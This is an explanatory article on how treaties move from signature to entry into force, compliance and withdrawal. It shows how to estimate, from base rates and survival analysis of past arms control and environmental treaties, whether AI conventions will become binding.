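# How often technology treaties become binding, and what that implies for AI conventions

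## The steps from signature to compliance

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States have concluded treaties to ban weapons, cut pollution, pursue computer crime across borders and protect personal data. Recently they have begun to make treaties on artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened an AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Signing is an early step that usually leaves a state free of nearly all the treaty's obligations, and much can still delay or weaken the treaty's effect on what governments do. The treaty may take years to enter into force. Important states may never join, or may join but exclude the clauses that would constrain them most. Some members later leave, and some stay but break the rules.

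Anyone forecasting whether a new treaty will matter has to estimate each of these losses, which occur at the legal steps. Most of the rules for those steps are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, itself a treaty that was slow to take effect. According to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the official British print of the text, Britain ratified the convention in June 1971, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980.

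### From an agreed text to ratification

Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles its wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draft the treaty or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions, ended on 9 August 1996 without the consensus that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva required, according to *30 years later* (2026) from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). The UN General Assembly instead adopted the text by vote on 10 September. A state that loses such a vote has no obligations under the treaty, so adoption is weak evidence about who will join.

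Signature comes next. A few treaties, mostly bilateral ones, bind a state as soon as it signs. Multilateral treaties are usually signed "subject to ratification". The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide for governments, explains that this gives states time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. There is generally no deadline for ratifying. The United States signed the test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it by 51 to 48 in 1999, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports. The United States remains a signatory and has still not ratified the treaty.

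To complete ratification after domestic approval, a state must deposit an instrument of ratification, a short document signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. It deposits this with the treaty's depositary, the official keeper of the text, which for more than 550 treaties is the UN Secretary-General. Newspapers tend to write that a country "has ratified" a treaty when its parliament votes. Forecasters who count parliamentary votes will therefore count ratifications before they are complete, so the depositary's list is a safer source. "Acceptance" and "approval" of a treaty have the same legal effect as ratification. So does "accession", which lets a state join in one step without having signed.

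When the treaty enters into force for a state that has ratified it, that state becomes a party and must perform the treaty in good faith. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify non-performance. The state must then implement the treaty, for example by passing statutes, setting budgets, appointing inspectors or destroying a stockpile, and after that it must continue year after year to comply with the treaty's terms.

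How much a state must implement depends on the treaty's text. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* describes framework conventions as treaties that begin with underspecified obligations, which later agreements called protocols fill in. A state can ratify and comply with such a convention without changing much.

### What a signatory owes before it ratifies

A signature does carry one duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its "object and purpose" until the state has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. The duty also applies to states that have ratified and are waiting for the treaty to enter into force, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Because the convention does not define "unduly", it is unclear whether the duty still applies to states that have ratified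 the test ban treaty, which is thirty years old and not yet in force.

Article 18 imposes only a limited duty. A signatory takes on no positive obligations, according to the *Treaty Handbook*, and the acts that Article 18 prohibits depend a lot on the kind of treaty. Exploding a nuclear device would surely defeat the purpose of a test ban, but a signatory that files no reports probably hasn't defeated the purpose of a treaty about annual reporting. A treaty made up mainly of duties to assess, document and consult would be much like the reporting treaty.

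Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, says Russia is still a signatory and so still may not act against the treaty's object or purpose. That would give Russia the same legal duty as the United States. Either country could end its duty by announcing that it will not become a party, and Article 18 doesn't require the announcement to take any particular form.

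### How many ratifications, and whose

If a treaty doesn't specify when it enters into force, it does so once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, notes that this default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal consent is so hard to get. Drafters instead set a threshold in the treaty itself.

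Some treaties need only two ratifications to enter into force. This was the requirement for the 1956 supplementary convention on slavery, and it is the standard for conventions of the International Labour Organization, according to the ILO's *Final provisions of Conventions*. The 2003 tobacco convention required forty, as does the United Nations convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, required sixty. There is usually a waiting period after the last required ratification is deposited, such as ninety days for the tobacco convention and twelve months for the law of the sea convention. A high requirement ensures broad participation, but every ratification counts equally, so forty small states could have brought the tobacco convention into force without a single large cigarette producer.

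Some drafters therefore specify whose ratifications count. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed only eleven ratifications, but they had to represent two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Under both formulas, no single small emitter or consumer could prevent the treaty from taking effect.

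The test ban went further and named 44 states that must all ratify before the treaty can enter into force. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time* (2026), nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing on 31 August 2026: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification. Tonga's ratification in July had raised the total to 179 but did not bring the treaty closer to entry into force, because Tonga is not on the list. News reports sometimes call the 179 states "parties", but under the Vienna definition a treaty has no parties until it is in force. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*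 (2026), a Russian newspaper's explainer dated 16 November, still gives the 44 ratifications as the condition for entry into force.

The *Final Clauses* handbook acknowledges that requirements of this sort normally cause delay, but explains that drafters accept them because they ensure that the states with the largest stake take part from the start. The choice of threshold therefore affects whether a treaty is more likely to fall short before or after it enters into force. A treaty that needs only two ratifications can take effect within months among states for which it changes little. One that needs ratification by a list of major powers may be delayed for decades, but if it ever takes effect, all of those powers will have joined. Speed of entry into force is thus a poor measure of success when comparing treaties with different rules.

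### Reservations, declarations and withdrawal

A state can ratify a treaty without accepting every provision in full by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state. The other parties are then released to the same extent in their dealings with the reserving state. The Vienna Convention permits a reservation unless the treaty bans it, the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Rome Statute and many environmental treaties ban all reservations.

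Elsewhere, only the other states police reservations, and they have little power to do so. A state that raises no objection within twelve months has accepted the reservation, and even an objection leaves the treaty in force between the two states unless the objector says otherwise. The *Treaty Handbook* mentions that many states have made their duties under the main covenant on civil and political rights, and under the convention on discrimination against women, subject to their own domestic law. Many other parties objected, but the reserving states remained in the treaties.

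Declarations are supposed to be milder than reservations. In an interpretative declaration, a state explains how it reads a provision without changing what the provision requires. Other declarations take up an option in the treaty. For example, a party to the Convention against Torture may declare that it accepts a committee's power to hear complaints against it, and a party that makes no such declaration is not subject to that procedure. But calling a statement a declaration does not prevent it from being a reservation. The handbook reproduces an objection to one state's "declaration" under the disability convention, in which that state disclaimed any provision incompatible with its own rules. The objecting state called it a reservation, with good reason.

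Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is one party's lawful exit from a treaty. Most treaties have a clause that allows it after a notice period. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that without such a clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the state must give twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the covenant on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave the covenant, while the Secretary-General rejected the attempt because North Korea needed the consent of all the other parties. Helfer points out that a state that stops performing after a failed exit is still a party and may be in breach.

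### Four meanings of "binding"

People who write forecasting questions often ask whether a treaty will be "binding" without saying which sense they mean, so two forecasters who agree on every fact can give very different probabilities.

In the narrowest sense, a treaty is "binding" when it is *in force*. It has then met its threshold for taking effect, which may be as few as two ratifications, and it creates legal duties only for its parties.

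A more demanding sense is *in force for the important states*. A useful measure of this is weighted coverage, the share of the regulated activity (emissions, warheads, computing power) in states with obligations under the treaty. A treaty with 150 parties can have low coverage if the states that account for most of the regulated activity haven't joined.

A treaty is *enforceable* if somebody can impose a consequence for a breach. The default remedy, in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, is weak. It lets the other parties suspend or end a treaty in response to a serious breach. That may work for a trade agreement, but it makes little sense for a pollution limit, because suspending the limit only adds to the pollution. Some treaties have further procedures, such as the detailed one for non-compliance that the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted in 1992. A treaty without any such procedure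 is still law for its parties.

A treaty is *obeyed* when states do what its text requires. IPPNW regards every signatory of the test ban as compliant, although the treaty has never entered into force. The Korea Times quotes the head of the treaty's organisation as counting more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades, which supports that view. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. If their denials are true, signatories are obeying a treaty that is not binding in any of the other senses.

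Compliance is behaviour that matches a treaty's rules, whatever the reason, while effectiveness is the change that the treaty itself caused. A landlocked country with no fishing fleet complies fully with a ban on whaling, but the ban has not changed its behaviour. A treaty can also be effective without full compliance. If a government promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 30 per cent only because of that promise, it has broken the treaty, but the treaty has still reduced emissions. The compliance record on nuclear tests is strong, but states had also agreed a moratorium on testing, so the treaty alone does not explain that record.

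### Base rates and the chain of probabilities

The natural starting point for a forecast is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. The cases chosen as comparable form the reference class, and this choice can affect the forecast more than the arithmetic does.

In a hypothetical record of 20 treaties, 14 entered into force within five years of opening for signature, a base rate of 70 per cent. Suppose a new treaty needs ratification by a list of named powers. Only five of the 20 had such a rule, and two of those entered into force within five years, a rate of 40 per cent. These five resemble the new treaty more closely, but with so few cases, one different outcome would have moved the rate by 20 points. A sensible forecast probably lies between the two rates, nearer to 40 per cent if there is good reason to think that the rule caused the delays.

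One base rate covers one step. For a treaty that is already open for signature, the probability that it works through the law by a given date is a product:

P(works) = P(F) × P(K | F) × P(B | F, K) × P(C | F, K, B) × P(E | F, K, B, C)

The bar means "given that", and the letters stand for these events:

- F: the treaty is in force by the date.
- K: the key states are parties, so that weighted coverage exceeds a level that the forecaster fixes in advance.
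- B: the main obligations still bind those states, which have neither excluded them by reservation nor withdrawn.
- C: those states comply.
- E: the treaty caused a meaningful part of that compliance.

For a treaty that has not yet been adopted, the calculation needs one more factor, the probability that negotiators agree on a text. Enforceability is not a separate factor because it matters only to the extent that it raises C, or lowers K by deterring states from joining.

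Five steps with an 80 per cent chance each have only a 33 per cent chance of all succeeding. Each chance has to be estimated on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded. For a treaty with the test ban's threshold, the chance of entry into force, P(F), is low, but the chance that the key states take part once it is in force, P(K | F), is close to 1, because the treaty cannot enter into force without them. A forecaster who multiplies that low P(F) by a general rate of great-power participation counts the same obstacle twice. For a treaty that needs only two ratifications, P(F) is high and P(K | F) is low.

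The product also leaves out the route by which states observe a treaty that is not in force. The full probability of observance is

P(C) = P(C | F) × P(F) + P(C | not F) × P(not F)

and the whole record of the test ban so far belongs to the second term. That term counts if the question is whether states will follow the rule. If the question is whether the treaty will bind them in law, it does not.

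## Choosing which treaties to count

Four choices mostly determine which past treaties enter a base rate: when a case starts, what counts as one case, which fields the sample covers, and how much a treaty must require of its parties to qualify.

### The starting point

How to count the World Health Organization (WHO) pandemic agreement depends on the starting point. According to WHO's *Outcome of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Body*, member states set up a body in 2021 to negotiate the text in time for the 77th World Health Assembly in May 2024. The assembly adopted the agreement a year late, in May 2025, without an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. According to WHO, the agreement opens for signature only after the assembly adopts that annex, and it enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. Negotiators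 did not finish the annex in time for the May 2026 assembly. Their target is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), dated 13 November. As of early December 2026, no state has been able to sign the agreement.

The treaty was proposed five years ago and adopted 18 months ago, but it has no signatures. A forecaster who counts from signature would therefore exclude it from the sample. Counting from proposal or adoption would include it as a censored case, meaning one still unresolved when the data end, and it would be a mistake to score it as a failure.

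Only a count that starts when treaties are proposed includes negotiations that failed. It is also the hardest count to make, because governments suggest many treaties, nobody keeps a full list, and the researcher has to decide which proposals were serious. Counting from adoption is easier because each treaty has a recorded date and a settled text, and the sample still includes treaties that states later ignored. Counting from signature suits studies of ratification delays, since the depositary publishes the date each state signed, but it leaves out governments that refused to sign.

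A sensible rule is to count only past treaties that got at least as far as the treaty in question has. The Council of Europe's AI convention has been open for signature since 2024, so failure to agree on a text is no longer a risk. For a treaty still under discussion, such as one on autonomous weapons, that may be the largest risk.

### Treaties or memberships

A count can use whole treaties or treaty-state pairs, each pair being one state's membership of one treaty. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses the UN Treaty Series, the public registry of treaties, to count 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. It also lists 572 "unilateral exits", in which one state left a treaty while others stayed. Dividing exits by ratifications gives a rate of 0.8 per cent, which is the figure to use for whether a particular member will leave. But 222 of the exits were the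 first from their treaty, so roughly 9 per cent of treaties lost at least one member this way, and that is the figure to use for whether any member will leave.

Counting state-treaty pairs gives far more cases, but they are not independent. One state's exit makes others more likely, which is why Schmidt based his main analysis on the 222 initial exits. Anyone who treats 74,255 ratifications as independent will be much too confident in the result. Large treaties also dominate a count of pairs, since a treaty with 190 members has 19 times the weight of one with ten.

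A forecaster who counts pairs must also decide which states to include in the denominator. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is in force, so it is a success in a count of treaties. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the treaty's 95 signatories have not ratified it, which implies a ratification rate of 78 per cent. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states, whose weapons the treaty would ban, has signed it, so the rate among them is zero.

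### Field and depth

Schmidt tags 1,049 of his treaties as economic, 454 as environmental, 396 as concerning human rights and 244 as concerning security, with some overlap. A base rate from the whole registry therefore reflects economic agreements more than any other kind. Security treaties make up less than a tenth of the total, so they hardly affect it.

The argument for keeping fields apart is that a broken promise harms the other parties more in some fields than in others. In Schmidt's account, a state that honours a security treaty is exposed if a rival cheats, whereas the harm from leaving an environmental treaty is spread thinly over many countries, and leaving a human rights treaty does other states little harm. An AI convention about human rights may therefore be a poor guide to a treaty that limits military AI, even though both concern the same technology. The argument for pooling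 fields is that a narrow class contains too few cases.

A treaty's depth is how much it requires states to change. If most treaties in the sample are shallow, the base rate will overstate the chance that a demanding treaty becomes binding.

Depth is hard to measure. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, the procedures for checking compliance. The score combines six features, including the number of checking mechanisms, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections are automatic. START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scores 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82, although it bans an entire class of weapons, so the score measures how closely compliance is checked rather than how much a treaty requires. The ranking also depends on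 how the features are weighted. The paper gives the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and changing the weights in its online tool reorders the treaties.

Whatever measure forecasters use, they should sort the treaties by depth before looking at what happened to them. Otherwise, they may be tempted to label treaties shallow because they succeeded.

### The main datasets

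Schmidt's data cover all fields. For arms control alone, Uppsala University maintains AMC Data, which the Alva Myrdal Centre released in June 2024 and expanded a year later. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the dataset. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, lists all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where they exist. For the environment, the IEA Database Project, which Ronald Mitchell started in 2002 and Université Laval now hosts, publishes the dates, members and texts of international environmental agreements. It contains over 1,100 multilateral agreements, 1,500 bilateral ones and more than 250 others, according to the University of Oregon's *International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database Project*.

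| Dataset | Size | Period | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Treaty Series data (Schmidt) | 2,579 multilateral treaties | 1945–2010 | Treaties that no state ratified; states that stopped complying without formally leaving |
| AMC Data (Alva Myrdal Centre) | 128 agreements | 1817–2021 | Talks that produced no agreement; some membership figures differ from UN records |
| Proposed arms control agreements (Kreps) | No count in the catalogue entry | Since 1945 | Other fields; no test in the catalogue entry for what counts as "proposed" |
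| Environmental agreements (IEA Database Project) | Over 2,800 agreements | Historic and current | Non-binding texts; bilateral agreements less complete |

Each dataset has quirks that can distort a simple count. AMC Data includes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political agreement designed to avoid a ratification vote in the US Senate. Sánchez García and colleagues point out that it appears as 100 per cent unratified. They also found 33 signatories of the Arms Trade Treaty without a ratification in the database, compared with 25 in current UN records. The environmental files list protocols and amendments as well as conventions, so one successful convention with a dozen amendments can take up thirteen rows. A forecaster can group these related agreements using the legal links that the project records.

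### Talks that produced no treaty, or a weaker one

Apart from Kreps's list, these datasets contain only agreements that negotiators completed, so they are subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by the cases that completed it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspection system. Its members began negotiating a protocol to add one in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of political will among major powers. A list of concluded agreements would count the convention as a success and omit the protocol. It would also omit the fissile material cut-off treaty, a proposed ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General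 Assembly called for that treaty in 1993 and the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995, but the conference works by consensus and has never produced a text.

Other negotiations produce a text by leaving out or postponing the disputed issues. The pandemic agreement put off the dispute over sharing pathogens and vaccines. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* reports that the agreement also denies WHO any authority to direct national laws or to require lockdowns or vaccination. If sixty states ratify it, a dataset that records only entry into force will score it the same as a treaty with strict obligations. A more useful dataset would also code each treaty's content.

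Survivorship bias can also mislead treaty designers. In AMC Data, Sánchez García and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. Strict inspection could still hurt a treaty's chances, because proposals with more inspection than a major power would accept, like the 2001 protocol, may never have become treaties and so would be missing from the data.

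One remedy is to start from what states might have regulated. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and studied 29 episodes, including failed negotiations. They left out components such as microprocessors and supporting technologies such as cryptography. No international agreement limits these, so including them would have added support for the theory's prediction that states fail to control technologies that are widely used and hard to tell apart from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe excluded them partly because states had little to gain from restraint. The same reasoning applies to any count of failures, because no negotiation failed where nobody sought a treaty.

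### How often serious proposals reach signature

The best available estimate comes from *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013), a dissertation covering 43 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010. Thirty-five of them, or 81 per cent, produced an agreement, though the dissertation gives 78 per cent. About three-quarters of the negotiations had ended within four years, successfully or not. Among those still running after four years, the success rate over the next six years was only 50 per cent.

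The 81 per cent rate is probably too high for a new proposal. Nelson counts only negotiations, which leaves out ideas that never reached that stage. She also excluded talks that didn't involve the United States, had too little documentation in English, included more than 55 states, or concerned protocols to existing treaties. The last rule alone would exclude the biological weapons protocol. Her exclusions also removed successes, including the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions, so the direction of the bias isn't certain. Still, failed talks tend to leave fewer documents than treaties do. With the successes held at 35, another 27 failures would bring the rate down to 50 per cent.

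The definition of success affects the rate just as much. Nelson's team could establish the legal status of 34 agreements, of which 24 were binding. If only binding agreements count as successes, the rate falls to 24 out of 42, or 57 per cent.

The success rate rises if a failed negotiation and the treaty that followed it count as one case. Nelson treats the 1986 Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev as a failure and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a separate success, although many see the summit as the treaty's foundation. She also separates the long, fruitless talks on cutting conventional forces in Europe from the 1990 treaty that followed them. Counting each pair as a single success gives 35 successes in 41 cases, or 85 per cent.

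For formal arms control talks that include the United States, a reasonable starting estimate is about an 80 per cent chance of some agreement and a little under 60 per cent for a binding one. A proposal that has not reached formal talks must have a lower chance, but we can't tell from these 43 cases how much lower. Kreps's list of proposals is the natural place to look, after checking how it defines a proposal.

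### Estimating a rate from a few cases

Narrowing the sample by field, depth and starting point can easily leave four or five cases, too few for a reliable raw rate. If all of them succeeded, the raw rate would be 100 per cent, which would imply that failure is impossible.

A standard remedy is to begin with a prior, a statement of which success rates are plausible before the data come in. The Beta distribution is convenient for this. It has two parameters, a and b, which work like a successes and b failures that the forecaster has already seen. After s successes in n cases, the estimate is

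(s + a) / (n + a + b)

Setting a and b to 1 makes the prior uniform, so every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible at the start. After three successes in four cases, the probability that the next comparable case succeeds is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67 per cent, instead of the raw 75. The updated distribution, Beta(4, 2), gives a 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate of 28 to 95 per cent, so four cases still leave a wide range of rates plausible.

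Applying the same calculation to the counts in Nelson's dissertation shows that some of the differences between fields support only weak conclusions. A negotiation may be counted in more than one field.

| Negotiations | Agreements reached | Raw rate | Estimate with uniform prior | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 of 43 | 81% | 80% | 67–90% |
| Nuclear | 16 of 20 | 80% | 77% | 58–92% |
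| Conventional weapons | 5 of 7 | 71% | 67% | 35–91% |
| Chemical and biological | 5 of 5 | 100% | 86% | 54–100% |
| Sea and space | 3 of 8 | 38% | 40% | 14–70% |

Talks on sea and space weapons look harder than the rest, but their interval overlaps with every other interval in the table. The intervals account only for the small number of cases, not for failed talks that are missing from the data.

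A uniform prior leaves out what is known about less similar treaties. In the earlier hypothetical record of 20 treaties, two of the five close matches entered into force within five years, as did 12 of the 15 looser ones. The close matches alone, with a uniform prior, give an estimate of 43 per cent. A forecaster might instead count each looser match as a fifth of a case, which makes a prior of 2.4 successes and 0.6 failures. The estimate is then (2 + 2.4) / (5 + 3), or 55 per cent. Counting each as a third of a case gives 60 per cent. The weight is a judgement about how much the looser cases resemble the new treaty, and a forecaster should publish it along with the estimate.

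## How long arms control and environmental treaties take to enter into force

To estimate P(F), the chance that a treaty is in force by a given date, a forecaster needs to know how long comparable treaties took. The table below shows the time from opening for signature to entry into force for eight arms control agreements and nine environmental ones. The threshold column includes any waiting period after the last required ratification.

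| Treaty | Field | Opened | Threshold | In force | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Arms | 1 Jul 1968 | US, UK, Soviet Union and 40 others | 5 Mar 1970 | 1.7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Arms | 10 Apr 1972 | 22, including the same three | 26 Mar 1975 | 3.0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Arms | 13 Jan 1993 | 65, then 180 days | 29 Apr 1997 | 4.3 |
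| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Arms | 24 Sep 1996 | 44 named states, then 180 days | Not in force on 5 Dec 2026 | 30.2 so far |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Arms | 3 Dec 1997 | 40, then about five months | 1 Mar 1999 | 1.2 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Arms | 3 Dec 2008 | 30, then about five months | 1 Aug 2010 | 1.7 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Arms | 3 Jun 2013 | 50, then 90 days | 24 Dec 2014 | 1.6 |
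| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Arms | 20 Sep 2017 | 50, then 90 days | 22 Jan 2021 | 3.3 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Environment | 10 Dec 1982 | 60, then 12 months | 16 Nov 1994 | 11.9 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Environment | 16 Sep 1987 | 11, with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 1 Jan 1989 | 1.3 |
| Basel Convention (hazardous waste) | Environment | 22 Mar 1989 | 20, then 90 days | 5 May 1992 | 3.1 |
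| Basel Ban Amendment | Environment | 22 Sep 1995 (adopted) | Three-quarters of the 1995 parties, then 90 days | 5 Dec 2019 | 24.2 |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | Environment | 16 Mar 1998 | 55, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide, then 90 days | 16 Feb 2005 | 6.9 |
| Stockholm Convention (persistent pollutants) | Environment | 23 May 2001 | 50, then 90 days | 17 May 2004 | 3.0 |
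| Minamata Convention (mercury) | Environment | 10 Oct 2013 | 50, then 90 days | 16 Aug 2017 | 3.8 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | Environment | 22 Apr 2016 | 55, with 55% of global emissions, then 30 days | 4 Nov 2016 | 0.5 |
| High seas treaty | Environment | 20 Sep 2023 | 60, then 120 days | 17 Jan 2026 | 2.3 |

Most of these dates come from depositary records such as the UN Treaty Collection's *Arms Trade Treaty*, which lists the day each state signed and ratified. For the two climate treaties, the opening date is the day of the first signatures listed in ECOLEX, an environmental law database, under *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* and *Paris Agreement*. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention are deposited with the American, British and Russian governments. The dates for those two and for the Montreal, Basel and Stockholm agreements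 are the generally published ones, as is the opening date of the cluster munitions convention. The Ban Amendment changed an existing convention and never opened for signature, so its lag is measured from adoption.

Seven of the eight arms control treaties are in force. They took between 1.2 and 4.3 years to enter into force, with a median of 1.7. The nine environmental agreements took between 0.5 and 24.2 years, with a median of 3.1, and leaving out the Ban Amendment doesn't change that median. All 17 are prominent, and the sample omits obscure treaties that stalled after a handful of ratifications, so a treaty that few governments care about would probably take longer than these figures suggest.

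### Pending treaties and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

The seven arms control treaties in force had an average lag of 2.4 years. This excludes the slowest of the eight treaties, the test ban, which is still not in force after 30.2 years. Using 30.2 years as its lag raises the average to 5.9 years, and each further year of delay adds another month and a half. The true average for all eight can't be calculated until the test ban's final lag is known. The median is a better measure because it stays at 2.3 years, halfway between the fourth and fifth lags, however long the test ban takes.

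A median is only one point, though, and forecasting questions have deadlines. The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method in 1958 that estimates the share of cases still pending after any length of time, and it uses each censored case for as long as anyone has observed it. The formula is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over every time tᵢ up to t at which a treaty entered into force

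S(t) is the share of treaties still pending after t years, nᵢ is the number pending and under observation just before tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that entered into force at tᵢ.

For the eight arms control treaties, S, the estimated share not yet in force, starts at 1. The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force first, after 1.2 years, when all eight were pending, so S falls to 7/8, or 0.875. The Arms Trade Treaty was next, with seven pending, so S falls to 0.875 × 6/7, or 0.75. The cluster munitions convention and the NPT bring it to 0.5, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention bring it to 0.125 after 4.3 years. Only the test ban has not entered into force, so S stays at 0.125 up to 30.2 years, where the data and the estimate end.

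This answer of one in eight is the same as a simple count would give, because the only censored case has been pending longer than any of the others took to enter into force. The method makes more difference when some treaties have been pending for less time, as on 1 July 2000. Ten of the agreements in the table had opened for signature by then (or been adopted, in the case of the Ban Amendment), and three were still pending: Kyoto after 2.3 years, the test ban after 3.8 and the Ban Amendment after 4.8.

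| Years since opening | Treaty | Pending just before | Multiply by | Share still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Mine Ban Treaty in force | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 1.3 | Montreal Protocol in force | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 1.7 | NPT in force | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 2.3 | Kyoto Protocol censored | 7 | no change | 70% |
| 3.0 | Biological Weapons Convention in force | 6 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 3.1 | Basel Convention in force | 5 | 4/5 | 47% |
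| 3.8 | Test ban censored | 4 | no change | 47% |
| 4.3 | Chemical Weapons Convention in force | 3 | 2/3 | 31% |
| 4.8 | Ban Amendment censored | 2 | no change | 31% |
| 11.9 | Law of the Sea Convention in force | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

When a censored treaty leaves the group, the estimate stays the same, but each later entry into force lowers it by more because fewer treaties remain. The drop to zero in the last row is based on a single treaty, so it means very little.

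A forecaster using the Kaplan-Meier method in mid-2000 would have estimated that 31 per cent of treaties are still pending after five years. Excluding the three treaties then pending would have lowered the estimate to one in seven, or 14 per cent. Four of the ten treaties took longer than five years, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate was closer but still too optimistic. The method assumes that pending treaties are no slower to enter into force than earlier treaties that were still pending at the same age. That assumption was wrong in 2000 because all three pending treaties had unusually demanding thresholds for entry into force.

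Applied to all 17 agreements as of 5 December 2026, the method gives these shares in force:

| Within | Arms control (8) | Environment (9) | All (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 11% | 6% |
| 2 years | 50% | 22% | 35% |
| 3 years | 63% | 44% | 53% |
| 5 years | 88% | 67% | 76% |
| 10 years | 88% | 78% | 82% |
| 25 years | 88% | 100% | 94% |

The three-year row is sensitive to small delays. The Biological Weapons Convention met that deadline by 15 days and the Stockholm Convention by six, and if both had missed it, the combined figure would be 41 per cent. The five-year row is more robust. With the uniform prior from the previous section, the five-year estimate is 80 per cent for arms control (95 per cent interval 52 to 97) and 64 per cent for the environment (35 to 88). These intervals overlap so much that the apparent advantage of arms control could easily be due to chance. Pooling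 the fields gives 74 per cent (52 to 90).

Four of the 17 treaties were still pending after five years, and only one of them, the Kyoto Protocol, entered into force in the next five. With the same prior, the estimated chance that a treaty still pending after five years enters into force in the next five is 33 per cent, with an interval from 5 to 72 per cent.

### The number of ratifications required

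Ten of the agreements required only a fixed number of ratifications, from any states. That number was only loosely related to how long they took to enter into force. The Basel Convention needed 20 ratifications and took 3.1 years, while the Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 and took 1.2 years. The four treaties that needed 50 took between 1.6 and 3.8 years, and the two that needed 60 took 2.3 and 11.9 years.

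Once a treaty has the required number of ratifications, its date of entry into force can be calculated. The high seas treaty received its sixtieth ratification on 19 September 2025 and entered into force after the required 120 days, on 17 January 2026. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it had 83 parties by that day.

Ratifications accumulate toward the threshold much less regularly, because governments like to ratify together on symbolic dates. Eighteen states ratified the Arms Trade Treaty on 2 April 2014, the first anniversary of its adoption, providing more than a third of the ratifications it needed to enter into force. The UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* records another 18 ratifications of the high seas treaty on 9 June 2025, the opening day of a UN ocean conference in Nice. Extrapolating from the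 monthly average would have missed both jumps. Forecasters do better to look for the next summit or anniversary and check which governments have finished their domestic procedures and could ratify then.

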